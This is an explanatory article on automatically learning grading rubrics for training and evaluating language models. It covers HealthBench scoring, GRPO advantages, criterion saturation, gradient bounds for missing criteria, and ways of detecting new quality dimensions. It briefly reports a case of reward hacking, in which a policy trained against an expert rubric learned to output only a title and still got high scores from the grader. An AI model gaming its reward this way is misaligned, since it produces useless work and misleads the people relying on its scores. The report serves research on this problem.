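# Learning Evaluation Rubrics Automatically: How Grading Criteria Are Discovered, Validated and Kept from Saturating

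## Rubrics, judges and who writes the criteria

A rubric is a set of written criteria, usually weighted, against which a grader scores an answer. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. In the past few years researchers have adopted rubrics to evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric by four properties: its criteria are written in natural language, are explicitly organised, divide into independent units, and allow graders to check each unit separately and reproducibly. Experts can write such criteria by hand. Automatic rubric learning uses software to do some or all of this work, looking for criteria in model outputs, human preferences, documents and older rubrics.

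### The parts and the score

Grading starts from a prompt, the request a user sends, and an answer, the text a model returns. A criterion is one item of the rubric and covers a single thing the answer should or should not do. Its weight is the number of points that depend on it. The judge is another language model, which receives the prompt, the answer and a criterion and returns a pass or a fail. Chen and colleagues call such yes-or-no criteria atomic, to distinguish them from analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions on a scale, and holistic ones, which give a single overall mark.

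A model that writes the criteria is a rubric generator. Developers can also use the scores to train a model. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and each answer sampled from it during training is a rollout.

The usual score is a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts divided by the total positive weight:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

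Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so an answer that meets one loses points. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses weights between −10 and 10. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) states HealthBench's scoring protocol in mathematical notation.

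The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation of the benchmark, gives an example prompt from a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants to start her on insulin. She is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. Suppose four of the criteria given there are applied to an answer that explains the treatment and monitoring well, ignores her fear of needles, and invents a clinical detail.

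| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the indication for insulin | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | 7 | yes | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | no | 0 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | yes | −8 |

The points add up to 4 and the positive weights to 18, so the score is 4/18, or 0.22. Without the fabrication it would be 12/18, or 0.67. An answer that only fabricated would score −0.44. HealthBench allows negative scores for single conversations, then averages over all of them and clips the mean to the range from 0 to 1. The weights depend a good deal on the opinion of the person who wrote the rubric, who decided in this example that one fabrication should lose more points than any single merit gains.

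### Why one overall score was not enough

Mathematics and code can be graded without rubrics or judges. A program compares the final number with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and developers can train a model directly on the result, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The insulin question has no such answer key. The older workaround was a single overall score, either from a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer) or from a judge that rates the answer from 1 to 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference-based reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of human comparisons. A single rating also doesn't show what was wrong with the answer.

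Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, proposed rubrics as the middle ground and used them as the training signal. A task with a checkable answer is then a special case whose rubric has one criterion of weight 1. They set four requirements for a good rubric. It should rest on expert guidance, ideally from human experts and otherwise from a good proxy such as a reference answer (an example of good work). It should cover the different ways an answer can be good or bad, including common mistakes. It should weight criteria by importance, so that factual correctness counts for more than style. Each criterion should be self-contained, so that a judge can check it without specialist knowledge or outside material.

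Training on such scores usually relies on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the developers sample a group of rollouts and score every one. They subtract the group's mean score from each and divide by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

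The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm adjusts the policy for each rollout. Rollouts above the mean become more likely and those below it less likely, while a penalty term limits how far the policy moves from a reference model. Suppose that four rollouts for the insulin prompt score 0.22, 0.67, 0.67 and 1.00. Their mean is 0.64 and their advantages are about −1.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3, so the worst and best rollouts account for nearly all of the adjustment. Earlier algorithms needed a separate learned model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward; here the group's mean serves as that estimate. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with others to the same prompt. A criterion that all four rollouts satisfy therefore adds the same amount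 to each score and cancels out.

Gunjal and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both using reference answers. The model generated 16 responses per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The best variant beat a baseline trained on 1-to-10 ratings alone by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The HealthBench figure calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final test. However, the baseline had the same judge, and GPQA-Diamond is scored against an answer key.

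In the winning variant, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, weighing the criteria itself instead of using the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle, though easier to interpret. A further experiment also favored dropping them, since removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score on a subset of HealthBench from 37.2% to 38.8%. Cutting the rubric down to its essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. In these runs, the choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weights.

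Rubrics and reference answers appear to supply much of the same information that bare ratings lack, though the best result in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments used both. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, a policy trained with bare ratings scored 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each rollout with a reference answer, while still giving one rating, raised the score to 31.7%. Model-written rubrics led to 32.0% without a reference answer and 35.9% with one. The weakest rubric variant led the reference-guided rating by only 0.3 points, although the paper describes that lead as significant.

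Rubrics also made smaller judges more usable, though unevenly. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge during training, the rubric raised the resulting policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, but the gain was only 0.1 points with the 14-billion-parameter version.

### Three sources of criteria

The option that takes the least work is a fixed general checklist used for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried one with four items, for whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. Training with it produced a worse policy than training with prompt-specific rubrics, which they attributed to the generic list omitting each prompt's particular requirements and common mistakes. A longer list can do better within one field. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark for women's health, applies 23 criteria in eight categories to all its questions. An answer loses 5 points for failing a safety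 criterion and 1 for a formatting lapse, so a well-formatted but dangerous answer cannot score well. A fixed list only has to be written once, but it can't include criteria specific to one prompt, such as a particular patient's fear of needles.

Having experts write criteria for each prompt removes that limit, but it takes a lot of expert work. For HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped produce 5,000 conversations with more than 48,000 criteria, close to ten per conversation. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. Most of the rest test whether the answer responds to context, for instance by asking for missing information. Physicians also gave more than 60,000 verdicts on whether a given answer meets a given criterion, which anyone can use to check a judge model.

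Rubrics based on expert answers can have far more than ten criteria per case. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, had clinicians draft model answers to five clinical scenarios and derived 184 criteria from those answers. The three models they tested passed 80–90% of the least important criteria but only 32.4–41.7% of the critical ones. Five scenarios are too few to give a general rate, but they show how a case-specific rubric weighted by importance can reveal this gap. The average of 37 criteria per scenario also helps explain why such sets stay small.

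A rubric generator removes most of the labour of writing criteria. The medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues contains about 155,000 criteria for some 20,000 prompts, more than three times as many criteria as HealthBench, and their science dataset has nearly as many. Policies trained on generated criteria performed nearly as well as policies trained on criteria written by physicians. The choice of generator made only a modest difference. When the generators had no reference answers, training on GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for rubrics from the much smaller Qwen-7B-Instruct.

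Such criteria inherit the reference answer's content, including any errors. In one published sample, a patient has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, and the generator made that dose an essential criterion. An answer that argued well for a different dose would fail that criterion.

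Small wording errors are harder to notice at this volume. The generator's instructions call for "pitfall" criteria, which cover common mistakes and carry negative weights. In the acidosis sample, the pitfall describes a fault: the answer does not mention the risks of overcorrection. In a chemistry sample, the pitfall says that the answer must not make a certain false assumption, which describes good conduct, yet it also has a weight of −1. Simply adding up the weights of the criteria met would therefore penalise a chemistry answer for avoiding the mistake. For training, Gunjal and colleagues gave every pitfall a positive weight of 0.9, on the understanding that all of them describe good conduct, so the acidosis item rewards an answer for omitting the risks. The final score was 37.2% with or without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble foreseeing which mistakes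 matter; the inconsistent wording may also have contributed.

### Where HealthBench stands now

When HealthBench was released, OpenAI's o3 led with 0.60, GPT-4o scored 0.32, and physicians who wrote answers without AI help scored 0.13. The physicians' score is a weaker measure of medical competence than it may seem, because answers earn credit for every positive criterion they touch and clinicians write briefly. *WHBench*'s experts averaged 94 words per answer, while models typically produce 200 to 500. OpenAI now corrects for length by subtracting 2.99 points (on a 100-point scale) for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers.

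OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in values revised on 22 September, reports a score of 58.3 on that adjusted scale for the company's newest flagship model. Comparing this with o3's 0.60 is risky because the grading set-up alone may move a score by several points. When Inspect Evals reran GPT-3.5 Turbo on the full benchmark with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the model scored 0.22, while the original paper reported 0.16. Comparisons within the system card are safer. The five models it lists score between 55.8 and 58.3, but they differ more on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 queries from clinicians, where they score between 51.8 and 64.7.

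OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models, the level above which differences between scores reflect grading error more than quality. The best model still misses two fifths of the points on the full test, but GPT-6 Astra scores 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which covers only 34 behaviours on which physicians strongly agree. One reading is that models now do most of what physicians agree on, and that many of the remaining points depend on one physician's view of one case. Consistent with OpenAI's assessment, the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, ran eight models from seven families on HealthBench and dropped it from a medical index because it separated them too weakly, but kept HealthBench Professional.

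The criteria written by 262 physicians distinguished the leading models for little more than a year, and OpenAI responded by having physicians write more. A rubric generator could produce a replacement much faster, but it could just as easily produce thousands of criteria that are fluent, easy to grade and irrelevant, and the score formula would count them the same way. Can a system keep finding criteria that matter, and how could anyone tell that they do?

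## When a criterion stops telling answers apart

A criterion helps compare answers only while some of them fail it. Half the answers may miss a requirement at the start of training, and all of them may meet it a few hundred steps later. The criterion is then saturated and no longer influences which answers the training favours. This problem motivates most systems that search for new criteria.

### What counts as saturated

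Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, call a criterion saturated when every rollout in the current group receives full credit for it:

$$s_{i,j} = m_j \quad \text{for all } i = 1, \dots, G$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the score of rollout $i$ on criterion $j$, $m_j$ is the maximum score for that criterion, and $G$ is the number of rollouts. For a pass-or-fail criterion, full credit is a pass. If a criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight, full credit means the fault is absent, so a criterion on invented clinical details is saturated when no answer contains any.

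Saturation is defined for one prompt, one policy and one group of rollouts, so a criterion can look saturated by chance. If 90% of a policy's answers would pass a criterion, all eight rollouts in a group still pass it 43% of the time. Smaller groups make the problem worse. Tian and colleagues drew four scores at random from existing groups of eight and measured how often a criterion looked saturated even though one of the other four scores was lower. The rate was 13.2%, and it fell to 4.7% when they drew six scores. Both figures treat the full group of eight as the truth, but a group of eight can also make a criterion look saturated by chance.

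A criterion also loses influence gradually before it saturates. If a share $p$ of answers pass, the standard deviation of the verdicts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half pass, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) applies this formula to whole mathematics problems and notes that the size of the policy update scales with the standard deviation.

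*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses "saturated" differently, for a run whose average reward is close to a sensible ceiling but whose answers within groups still differ. It uses "collapse" for when most groups have identical scores, and recommends logging the share of such groups from the start. In its example, a mathematics run levelled off and looked finished, but the policy was receiving almost no signal.

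### An example with eight rollouts

The insulin prompt from the previous section can show how saturation affects the remaining criteria. Suppose the rubric has four criteria worth 20 points in total, with clear formatting worth 2 points, or 10% of the score. Early in training, all eight rollouts explain the treatment and the monitoring. Four also address the patient's fear of needles. Two of those four are well formatted, and so are two of the other four. Later, all eight address the fear, and nothing else has changed.

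| Criterion | Weight | Early: passes | Early: effect on advantage | Later: passes | Later: effect on advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the indication for insulin | 5 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | 7 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 4 of 8 | ±0.95 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Is clearly formatted | 2 | 4 of 8 | ±0.32 | 4 of 8 | ±1 |

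In the early group the scores are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, two of each. The two criteria that everyone passes together add 0.6 to every score and to the mean of 0.8, so subtracting the mean removes their contribution. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, 0.158. Addressing the fear of needles counts three times as much as formatting, which matches their weights.

In the later group, four answers score 1.0 and four score 0.9. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Formatting is still worth only 2 points out of 20, but now it alone decides which answers become more likely, and it does so at full strength. The weight has dropped out of the calculation. When a single criterion varies and a share $p$ of the answers pass it, the advantages are

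$$\hat{A}_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

whatever the criterion is worth. One that carried 1% of the score would also produce ±1. Without the division, the formatting advantages would be only ±0.05.

*SAW* (2026) describes a tool-use task, trained with GRPO on equally weighted rewards, in which the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward kept changing. *GDPO* (2026) points out that, with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, standard GRPO gives an answer that is better on both rewards the same advantage as an answer that is better on only one. It proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them up. Applying the weights after this normalization should keep a minor criterion minor relative to the others.

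All of this assumes the reward is an explicit weighted sum. When the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best-performing variant, a criterion that every answer meets may not cancel exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation still enlarges any small differences in the judge's ratings.

### Conditions that resemble saturation

A criterion that no answer meets has the same effect on the update as a saturated one, because eight identical scores cancel out whether they are zeros or ones. *TRCA* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, therefore sets the advantage to zero both when every attempt succeeds and when every attempt fails. Unlike a saturated criterion, however, one that every answer fails may describe something the policy still has to learn, so Tian and colleagues keep such criteria.

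This kind of failure may be rare in practice. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined groups in which all eight answers received the same score. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these groups, and 0.2 or less in 2.2%. They conclude that the answers had satisfied all the criteria. The data don't quite support this, because 0.8 isn't full credit and the scores were overall ratings from a very small judge, Qwen3-1.7B. Ties can also arise when the policy produces nearly the same answer eight times, which no criterion could fix. Their method, RACE, tests for this by measuring how many three-word sequences recur across the answers and how similar the answers are in meaning.

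Noisy grading can hide saturation. Suppose all eight answers address the fear of needles and tie on everything else, but the judge wrongly fails one of them. That answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, so the policy learns from a grading error. A judge that wrongly fails 5% of good answers would make at least one such error in 34% of groups. Judges make errors often enough for this to matter. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compared several judge models with human verdicts on individual criteria, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges averaged 0.81 on general prompts and 0.77 on expert ones. Grading the same answers again would expose random errors, because a real difference should reappear.

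A judge can also be too generous. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for criterion points that don't depend on the required evidence. It tests for this by removing that evidence from an answer and checking whether the judge still awards the points. Vacuous credit makes a criterion look saturated even when the answers don't meet it.

Omission is a fault of the whole rubric and can occur with or without saturation. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention it and get full marks. One adds a detail about solubility that the question didn't call for, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues consider a merit. The rubric has no criterion for either addition, so deleting the limewater criterion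 wouldn't help it separate the two answers.

### What a missing criterion costs

Rezaei and colleagues, whose OnlineRubrics method derives new criteria from pairs of answers during training, offer a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They suppose that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of pass-or-fail criteria, of which the rubric contains only some:

$$U = w_E^\top f_E + w_I^\top f_I, \qquad R = w_E^\top f_E$$

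$U$ is the true quality and $R$ the rubric score. The vectors $f_E$ and $f_I$ hold the verdicts, each 0 or 1, on the explicit criteria in the rubric and on the implicit ones missing from it, and $w_E$ and $w_I$ hold their weights. Training on $U$ would move the policy along a gradient $g_U$, while training on $R$ moves it along $g_R$. Their Proposition 1 limits the gap between the two:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\right]}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

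$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the policy's score function, which describes how a small change in each of its parameters would change the log-probability of an answer. It is unrelated to rubric scores. The first factor is the square root of the score function's expected squared length, and the second is the sum of the absolute values of the missing criteria's weights.

The derivation takes two steps. Write $Y = U - R$ for the part of the quality that the rubric misses. The gap between the gradients is the expected value of $Y$ times the score function. The score function averages to zero, so subtracting the mean of $Y$ changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

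$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The other step replaces the variance with something simpler. A variance is never larger than the mean square, and since every verdict is 0 or 1, $Y$ can never exceed the total missing weight in size:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[Y^2] \;\le\; \lVert w_I \rVert_1^2$$

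Taking the square root gives the proposition. The published proof has equals signs in these last two places, where in general only "at most" holds, but the result is still correct. The bound could be halved, because a quantity confined to a range has a standard deviation of at most half the range's width.

The intermediate line, with the variance, is more informative than the final one. It shows that a missing criterion affects the gradient at a given point in training only if current answers differ on it. If every answer meets the criterion, it adds nothing to the variance of $Y$, however large its weight. This fits the arithmetic of saturation, and it suggests that a system should look for criteria that are important and met by only some answers.

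The assumptions are demanding. Quality has to be a sum of separate items, which rules out answers where one fatal error cancels every merit. Every criterion, whether already in the rubric or added later, has to be correct and correctly weighted. If a generator adds a criterion that isn't part of true quality, its weight is added to the error and the bound rises. This could easily happen in the limewater example. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded answers for calling the test specific to carbon dioxide would reward a false statement.

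Adding a true criterion with the right weight can make a rubric's gradient less accurate, even when it lowers the upper bound on the gradient's error. Suppose a rubric lacks two criteria, one worth 5 points for listing side effects and one worth −5 for alarming the patient, and every answer that does one also does the other. Together they add zero to every answer's score, so the rubric's gradient is already correct. Adding only the first criterion halves the bound but introduces an error.

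The proposition also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can change how much the remaining criteria count. In the early group of the insulin example, removing the needle criterion from the rubric would change formatting's advantage from ±0.32 to ±1. Rezaei and colleagues describe their method as a step toward tightening the bound, but don't claim that it recovers the full set of true criteria. The case for adding criteria therefore depends on experiments and on whether a generator can find true criteria.

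### How often criteria saturate

Tian and colleagues tracked saturation while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to write video scripts. Each request had its own rubric of three to eight criteria, and a larger model graded eight scripts per request. For three versions of their method, they plotted the cumulative share of initial criteria that all eight scripts for a request had fully satisfied at least once. The curves rise throughout training and steepen later.

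Some of that rise is unavoidable. A cumulative count can't fall, and training passed over each request only twice, so many criteria were graded for the first time during the first pass. The later steepening is better evidence that the policy had changed. Based on the paper's count of calls to the judge, roughly 31% of groups (3,336 of 10,688) in its best-performing version had at least one saturated criterion that the system then replaced. In 94% of those groups, no more than three criteria were saturated.

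Saturation in one group didn't reliably carry over to the next. Tian and colleagues followed up 940 of these replacements by sampling eight new scripts for the same request and grading them against the old criteria. All eight fully satisfied the old criteria in 56.0% of cases at the end of the first pass and in 66.3% by the end of training. In the other 44% of cases at the first check, the replaced criteria would have separated the new scripts. Judge error and chance in sampling the original eight probably both contributed.

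The evidence for whole rubrics is less clear. In their RACE experiments, Chen and colleagues reran EvoLM, an earlier method that alternates between training the policy and training the rubric generator on a fixed schedule. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of groups in which every answer got the same score was 32% at step 200, between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. With a sample of 100, each figure has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, and only the last checkpoint suggests an increase. Under RACE, the share stayed near 24.5%, although the average spread of scores within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064 over the run.

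Before these measurements, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) argued in *Toward Evaluative Thinking* that a fixed grader eventually lumps subtle improvements together as "good enough". They model a grader as sorting answers into bins and giving every answer in a bin the same score, so improvements within a bin don't change the score. Their method, Meta Policy Optimization, has a second model rewrite the grader's rubric at regular intervals to try to split the bins.

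The paper assumes the collapse and doesn't measure it directly. Its nearest evidence is a set of 1,000 test essays graded with rubric versions from different stages of training. Early versions gave higher scores than late ones, which shows that they were more lenient but not that they were saturated. A rubric that took the same number of points off every essay would lower all the scores and leave every advantage unchanged. The spread of scores under each version would have been a better test.

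The method produced better essays. With a 32-billion-parameter grader, it reached an Elo rating (a scale based on head-to-head comparisons, here judged by GPT-4o) of 1168, against 1084 for a fixed rubric written by experts and 984 for the fixed initial one. The lead over the expert rubric corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. With a 72-billion-parameter grader, training on the expert rubric failed completely. The policy learned to write only a title, and the grader often gave it 4 or 5 points out of 5, so the scores alone would have looked much like those of a successful run. Two repeat runs failed as well. The gains don't carry over to every task. When Tian and colleagues adapted the method to video scripts, it scored 71.6, below the 72.8 of a fixed shared rubric.

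### Safety criteria that every answer meets

Suppose a rubric penalises answers that recommend a dangerous insulin dose, and none of the eight rollouts recommends one. The criterion is saturated, and deleting it would not change the next update, so a system that replaces saturated criteria could reasonably remove this one.

Dropping the criterion becomes a problem if a later rollout recommends such a dose. With the criterion in place and everything else tied, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight. Without it, the same rollout gets zero, or a positive advantage if another criterion rewards specific instructions. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model offers some protection, but only if the reference model was safe. Proposition 1 doesn't rule out this problem, because it describes a single update under the current policy, not how the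 policy may behave a hundred updates later.

Eight passes are also weak evidence of safety, because at 95% confidence they rule out only failure rates above about 31%. Keeping the criterion makes it possible to catch much rarer failures during training. With 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, a one-in-a-thousand failure would appear about every second step.

The same follow-up by Tian and colleagues provides the closest evidence on what happens after a criterion is removed. Of the new scripts, 86.6% fully satisfied the replaced criteria at the end of the first pass and 90.4% at the end of training, so the policy mostly kept the old behaviour without being rewarded for it directly. The effect of removing the criteria is still unknown, because the follow-up didn't test scripts from the policy that Tian and colleagues trained with the original rubrics unchanged. The criteria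 also concerned script quality, where a failure rate of one in ten may be tolerable, although the same rate would be alarming for insulin doses.

Keeping a saturated safety criterion takes little beyond the judge's time, and it doesn't affect the update until an answer fails or the judge makes a mistake. Saturated criteria are also worth keeping in benchmarks, because they can show that a later model has got worse. The case for retiring trivial criteria is stronger. When answers differ on only one criterion, GRPO penalises a failure equally whether that criterion is trivial or serious, so a single badly formatted answer would get the same advantage of −2.65 as a single unsafe one.

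## What counts as a new quality dimension

A system that retires a saturated criterion needs a replacement. Researchers describe the resulting change to the rubric as expansion, refinement or evolution, but these words cover at least four different changes. A new criterion may test a quality dimension (a respect in which answers can be better or worse) that the rubric did not cover. It may also test a narrower point within a dimension the rubric already covered, set a higher standard than an old criterion, or repeat an old criterion in other words. Any of these can make a rubric longer, but only a new dimension widens the range of qualities it measures.

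### One answer, four changes

Suppose an answer to the patient who is afraid of needles explains why her doctor recommends insulin, tells her to check her blood sugar before breakfast and at bedtime, reassures her that modern needles are short and thin, and organizes this under clear headings. It passes all four criteria of the insulin rubric. Here is one possible addition of each kind.

| Change | New criterion | Does the answer pass? |
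|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Responds to the patient's anxiety about injections | Yes |
| Higher bar | Offers at least two practical ways of coping with the fear of needles | No |
| Finer criterion | Explains what to do if blood sugar falls too low | No |
| New dimension | Asks which other medicines the patient takes | No |

The paraphrase gets the same verdict as "addresses the fear of needles" for every answer, unless the judge makes a mistake, so it adds no information. But it changes the score. If it also had a weight of 6, the fear of needles would account for 12 of 26 points instead of 6 of 20, or 46% instead of 30%.

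Any answer that meets the stricter criterion also meets the old one, but some answers meet only the old one. The stricter version can therefore separate answers that the old one no longer separates, though it tests the same thing. The criterion on low blood sugar belongs to the same dimension as the monitoring instructions, even though an answer can meet or miss it regardless of what it says about when to test. The question about medicines adds a new dimension, because the old criteria cover only what the answer tells the patient and how it looks, not whether it includes requests for missing information.

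Whether a criterion is a new dimension or a finer version of an old one depends on how broadly the old dimensions are defined. Someone who counts completeness as a dimension could put the question about medicines there, along with almost anything else an answer might leave out. HealthBench separates completeness from responding to context, so the question would count as a different dimension there. A claim that a system found new dimensions is therefore hard to judge without a list of the old ones.

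Real systems often make several of these changes at once. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that learns criteria from experts' inline comments. In one case, refinement made an existing criterion stricter by extending its citation requirement from systems and studies to include frameworks. It also added criteria on organisation, clarity, synthesis of the literature and positive feedback, which look more like new dimensions. The final rubric had nine criteria, but that count does not distinguish new dimensions from stricter versions of old ones.

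### Patterns in the grades

Long before language models, some education researchers tried to infer the dimensions of quality from the grades people gave. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many measured ones. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) applied it to the grades that 20 readers had given 38 essays. They found one large general factor, which indicated considerable agreement among the readers. Three weaker factors suggested distinct schools of thought, but they warned that these groupings might be due to chance.

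A much larger study followed at the same organisation, the Educational Testing Service. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives, and by design they used their own standards. They disagreed widely. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

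The standard model behind such an analysis treats the grade that reader $r$ gives paper $i$ as a mixture of the paper's values on a few factors:

$$x_{ir} = \sum_k \lambda_{rk} f_{ik} + e_{ir}$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is paper $i$'s value on factor $k$, $\lambda_{rk}$ is how much reader $r$ responds to that factor, and $e_{ir}$ is whatever remains. If a single factor explained all the agreement and every reader responded to it equally, a correlation of 0.31 would mean it accounted for 31% of the variation in each reader's grades. Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variation was random or peculiar to individual readers. Five schools of thought accounted for most of the systematic differences in the rest.

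These five factors describe groups of readers with similar tastes. To turn them into dimensions of writing, someone has to work out what each group was responding to. Even so, a factor that many people share is better evidence of a real dimension than a model-generated label.

The same analysis could work on a rubric, with criteria in place of readers and verdicts in place of grades. Verdicts on paraphrased criteria would correlate almost perfectly, while a criterion on a new dimension would fit the existing factors poorly. The analysis can't place a saturated criterion, because verdicts that never vary don't correlate with anything. The factors also depend on the answers in the sample. If stronger models write answers that are both safer and better organised, safety and organisation may look like one dimension even though a patient would care about them for different reasons.

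Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, go further and assume that all the criteria in a rubric measure one shared quality. They use a two-parameter item response model, which test designers usually write as

$$P(z_j = 1 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

In this model, $\theta$ is the answer's quality, $b_j$ is the difficulty of criterion $j$, and $a_j$ is how sharply the criterion separates answers just above that difficulty from answers just below it. Making a criterion stricter increases $b_j$, and a paraphrase has the same two values as the original. The model can't represent a new dimension because it has only one measure of quality. If a criterion for asking about other medicines were unrelated to everything else in the rubric, its $a_j$ would be close to zero and it would hardly affect the estimate of quality, however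 much it mattered to the patient. Assuming a single dimension can still be useful in training. Yazdani and colleagues report gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO on hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science.

### Categories, embeddings and the coding rate

Methods that analyse the wording of criteria can be used even when the verdicts don't vary. The simplest is to have a language model sort the criteria into categories and look for empty ones, though the result depends on which categories are used. The survey by Chen and colleagues, for instance, groups rubrics by whether their criteria come from the task, from observed model behaviour or from outside knowledge such as legal statutes. Under that scheme, the same criterion on low blood sugar could fall into any of the three categories, depending on whether it came from the patient's question, a common mistake in earlier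 answers or a clinical guideline.

An embedding model avoids fixed categories by turning each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Treating criteria with a high cosine as duplicates catches many paraphrases, but it probably also catches stricter versions of the same criterion. For example, a criterion that asks for one way of coping with needles shares nearly all its words with one that asks for three. A filter might discard the stricter one even though it still separates answers.

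Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, use embeddings to assemble a varied rubric. Their method, also known as Auto-Rubric, starts from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. A model writes criteria to explain each preference. A judge then applies them to the same pair, and if it picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. The criteria from all pairs go into a pool, from which an algorithm selects a core set with a high coding rate:

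$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{M}{n\,\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad M_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of selected criteria, $e_i$ is the embedding of criterion $i$, and the matrix $M$ holds the dot product of every pair of embeddings. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant grows with the volume that the embeddings span, so the rate is higher when they point in different directions. At each step, the algorithm adds the criterion that raises the rate most.

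For example, with natural logarithms and vectors of length 1, a single criterion has a rate of 0.805. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.099, adding one with a cosine of 0.9 raises it only to 0.875, and adding an exact copy leaves it unchanged. In a set of two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either one lowers the rate from 1.099 to 1.073, because dividing by $n$ reduces the uncopied criterion's contribution.

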